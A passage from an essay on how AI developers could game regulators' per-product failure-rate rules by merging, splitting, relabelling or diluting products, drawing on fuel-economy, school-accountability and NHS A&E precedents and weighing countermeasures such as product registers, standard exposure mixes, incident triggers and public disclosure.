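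A developer could also game the weights by relabelling failures. With critical failures counted as 10, it would have to reclassify 139 of the app's 200 failures as medium to bring the total under 1,000. A regulator could make this harder by publishing worked examples of each grade and having outside reviewers grade a sample of failures without knowing which product they came from. The grading would take reviewers' time, and the text of a conversation would often reveal the product.

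### Four ways around the rules

A developer that fails one of these rules could change what the rule counts instead of making the app safer. The table shows what would happen under the five rules the company can fail, with each critical failure counted as 10 in the last row. Products with fewer than 10,000 conversations a month are assumed to be exempt from every rule except the severity-weighted total, which counts every product's failures.

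| Rule | Merge the app into the assistant | Split the app into twenty | Add 1,900,000 safe automated conversations to the app | Launch eighteen safe products with 10,000 conversations each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every product at most 1 | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Pooled limit plus a cap of 5 | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Unweighted mean | passes (0.46) | passes (0.35) | passes (0.57) | passes (0.99) |
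| 100 failures per product | fails | app passes, assistant fails | fails | fails |
| Severity-weighted total | fails | fails | fails | fails |

The unweighted mean is the easiest to game, since all four methods work on it. The severity-weighted total resists all four because it doesn't depend on exposure or on how deployments are divided into products. But because it ignores exposure, it can't show whether a large company is dangerous or just large. The limit of 100 failures also ignores exposure, but splitting a product still defeats it. Dividing the app into two halves with 100 failures each would be enough.

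### Merging, or how a car became a truck

The developer could reclassify the companion app as a mode of the assistant by adding little more than a new menu. The combined product would pass at 0.71 per 10,000, although the app's users would face the same risk as before.

US car makers did something similar under fuel economy law, which averages cars and light trucks separately. According to CBS News' *Cars, Trucks And Cheating*, cars had to average 27.5 miles per gallon and light trucks only 20.7. DaimlerChrysler built the PT Cruiser on a small car's platform but gave it a flat rear floor and removable back seats, which was enough for regulators to accept it as a truck. This helped both averages, because at 27 miles per gallon the PT Cruiser would have slightly lowered the average of a car fleet that just met the standard, while it raised the truck average well above what the company's large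 sport utility vehicles achieved.

A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group, told CBS News that every PT Cruiser let the company sell one more "giant gas guzzler". Under the fleet formula, the effect is smaller for the largest vehicles. Roughly one PT Cruiser offsets a vehicle that gets 17 miles per gallon, but it takes about 1.6 to offset one that gets 15. This was legal, and the Environmental Protection Agency still treated the PT Cruiser as a car when it regulated pollution.

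Regulators eventually changed the definitions. WardsAuto's *CAFE Changes Stir Debate* reported that the revised truck rules closed the loophole the PT Cruiser had used. From model year 2011, according to the Department of Energy, two-wheel-drive sport utility vehicles of up to 6,000 pounds no longer counted as light trucks, but four-wheel-drive versions of the same vehicles still did. This left another loophole, because a maker could still get such a vehicle counted as a light truck by equipping it with four-wheel drive.

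For AI, a regulator could keep a register of products. Before each reporting period, the developer would list each product line's users, instructions and safeguards, and it would need approval to merge two lines. After an approved merger, it could keep reporting the old lines separately for a year. This would prevent the developer from hiding the companion app's results by merging it into the assistant just before a test.

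The register would burden honest developers. AI products change quickly, and a company might combine two of them for a good reason, such as letting users switch between work and conversation in one app. The regulator would need staff who could distinguish such cases from evasion, and it would have to decide how to handle users who switch mid-conversation. Small developers would have fewer people to do the paperwork, although they would also have less to register.

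### Splitting, and the problem with exemptions

Regulators have good reason to exempt small products, because their failure counts depend heavily on chance. But if the exemption covers products with fewer than 10,000 conversations, the developer can avoid the test by splitting the companion app into twenty apps with 5,000 conversations each.

This works only because the apps are exempt. Each of the twenty would have about ten failures a month, and three would be enough to prove that it exceeded the threshold.

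The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 gave American schools an exemption of this kind. A school had to meet annual targets for its pupils as a whole and for groups such as ethnic minorities and pupils with disabilities, but a group counted only if it reached a minimum size set by the state. Louisiana's minimum was 10 pupils. California's was 100, or 50 if the group made up at least 15% of those tested. *Analysis Finds Minority NCLB Scores Widely Excluded* (Olson and Jacobson, 2006) reports an Associated Press finding that about 1.9 million pupils were not covered by a target for their ethnic group. They included fewer than 2% of white pupils, about 10% of black and Hispanic pupils, and nearly half of American Indian pupils.

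One campaigner accused the states of gaming the system. State officials replied that the same pupils could still count in another group, such as those learning English, or in results for the whole district. The federal education department added that about 93% of pupils counted in an ethnic group. These are fair points, but we can infer little about American Indian pupils from the overall figure.

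There is less evidence that schools changed their numbers to stay under a minimum. In *Falling Below the Line*, Tuchman (2015) studied more than 1,000 schools in Arkansas, where the minimum was 40 pupils with disabilities. The share of these pupils was 1.5 percentage points lower when a school was below the minimum. However, a school that happens to have fewer such pupils in a given year is more likely to be below the minimum, so the link would probably exist without any manipulation. Tuchman explains that if schools had been avoiding the cutoff, many of them should have had just under 40 such pupils and few just over, but the actual distribution looked different.

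A regulator can counter splitting by testing all of a developer's exempt products together. The twenty apps would have 200 failures in 100,000 conversations, so they would fail the test. To dilute the group's failure rate enough to pass, the developer would have to launch about 190 safe products, each just under the size limit. That would be far harder to disguise than splitting.

The schools' experience shows the danger of going further. Some states combined disadvantaged groups into "super subgroups", and *ESSA Means the End of How These States Use ‘Super Subgroups’* (Ujifusa, 2016) reports that civil rights advocates objected that this masked how individual groups were doing. A 2015 law stopped states from using super subgroups in place of the separate ones. Yet the Institute of Education Sciences later suggested combining small groups so that schools with too few pupils in each would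 not escape attention. Both positions make sense, because combining groups does harm when it replaces separate tests but helps when the groups are too small to test separately.

Another option is to combine data over time. Education Next's *How State ESSA Accountability Plans Can Shine a Statistically Sound Light* examines ways to include more pupils by combining school years or grades. Combining several months of data from one AI product would avoid mixing in data from other products, but it would delay the result, and the developer might have changed the model in the meantime. Neither method helps much with a small developer whose only product has 5,000 conversations a month. A regulator could test similar apps from several small developers together to decide where to look more closely, but it would be unfair to penalise one developer for the others' failures.

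### Dilution in English hospitals

Suppose the companion app grows to 300,000 conversations at its current failure rate, which raises the company's pooled rate to 1.05 per 10,000 and makes it fail the pooled rule. The developer could write a script that asks the assistant about the weather 480,000 times a month, and the pooled rate would fall back to exactly 1. The same trick works inside a single product. The original app would need 1,900,000 such conversations to meet a limit of 1, but only 300,000 to meet a cap of 5, so the two-level rule is also easier to evade.

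English hospitals are an example of how this can happen without invented activity. The National Health Service (NHS) aimed to admit, treat or discharge 95% of patients in accident and emergency (A&E) departments within four hours. A hospital trust's figure combined its main department with minor injury units, where patients move through much faster. Guidance from 2015 allowed a trust to include a walk-in centre only if it was on the trust's grounds or under the trust's clinical responsibility.

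In October 2017, the body that oversaw the trusts emailed them, urging them to make sure they were counting all their activity and offering to help assign patients from other local centres to them. BBC News' *A&E stats may have to be recalculated* found at least six trusts whose figures improved that month, some by almost 5%, after they added off-site centres that they didn't run. Adding these centres could improve a trust's figure without any patient being seen sooner. Officials denied that they had meant to inflate the figures and said they wanted all trusts to report on the same basis.

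NHS England later estimated that the extra activity had changed the national figure by just 0.11 to 0.18 percentage points, according to BBC News' *A&E statistics 'worse than reported'*. Anyone who checked only the national figure would probably have missed a change that made a large difference to individual trusts.

In *Accident and Emergency Statistics in England*, a letter from the statistics regulator, Humpherson (2018) raised the issue with NHS England and stressed that users needed to be clear about the data's limitations. In a reply with the same title, Svenson (2018) confirmed that trusts had to leave out centres that weren't on their sites. They also had to report newly identified services in a separate return, which would not count towards official performance until a formal review had decided where the services belonged. The separate return is a useful model for AI. A developer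 could report a new kind of traffic immediately, but it would not lower the official failure rate until the regulator had approved it. The drawback is that the developer would get no credit for useful new services in the meantime.

The incentive to dilute remains. Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times* reports that major departments dealt with 60% of patients within four hours in the first three months of 2026, while smaller units dealt with 97%. The overall target for March 2026 was 82%. A trust with those two rates would meet the target if about 60% of its patients went to the smaller units, even though 40% of patients in its major department would wait longer than four hours.

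A *standard mix of exposure* removes this incentive. The regulator fixes a share *s*ₖ for each kind of use and applies it to the measured rates:

*R* = Σ *s*ₖ*r*ₖ

Shares of 80% for the assistant, 15% for the coding tool and 5% for the companion app give 0.40 + 0.03 + 1.00 = 1.43, so the company fails. Launching another safe coding tool no longer helps, because the share for coding stays at 15%. But the result now depends on the standard share the regulator chooses for companion apps. The company fails if that share is above about 2.7% and passes if it is lower. The figure also no longer measures how often the company's actual conversations fail, and the regulator needs a separate rule for developers that offer only one kind of product.

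The standard mix doesn't prevent dilution inside a product, since weather questions still lower the assistant's own rate. To prevent that, the regulator would have to measure automated traffic separately. It couldn't ignore that traffic, because businesses run many legitimate automated requests, and insecure code is just as dangerous when a script asked for it.

### Triggers and disclosure

Some protections don't depend on a rate. An *incident trigger* starts an investigation after a fixed number of credible reports of harm, whatever the product's size. It has no denominator, so automated traffic can't dilute it, and it can cover products that are exempt from statistical tests.

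But a simple trigger would often flag the wrong product. Suppose users report 1% of failures, the share of bad experiences that Instagram users reported in Meta's 2021 survey. The assistant would average 4.5 reports a month and the companion app 2. A trigger set at three reports would go off for the assistant in 83% of months and for the app in 32%. Counting only critical failures would solve this in the example, because the app produces all of them. The regulator should also add up reports across closely related products. Otherwise, a developer could split the app into twenty, and each would average one report every ten months. Developers could still suppress reports by making it hard to complain. So a trigger is better suited to starting an inquiry than to imposing a penalty.

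The easiest protection may be to publish the number of failures and conversations for every registered product. Under No Child Left Behind, most schools had to publish the results of groups that were too small to count towards their targets. An AI regulator could likewise exempt small products from the pass mark but not from reporting. Outsiders could then apply any of the six rules themselves, and merging or dilution would show up as a sudden change in the number of conversations.

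Breaking down a pooled figure can reveal worse performance in part of the service. NHS Providers' *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026) reports that 73.8% of all A&E patients were seen within four hours in December 2025. In newly published data that exclude minor injury units, the figure was 60.3%.

Developers might object that traffic figures are commercially sensitive, and a count of one or two failures in a tiny product could identify the person involved. The regulator could publish such figures in ranges or after a delay. Corrections have to be as visible as the original numbers. When NHS England estimated the effect of the added walk-in centres, it published the result on its website, but according to BBC News it did not link to it from the monthly figures or correct the spreadsheet of past results. Someone who downloaded that spreadsheet would still have found the old, better numbers.
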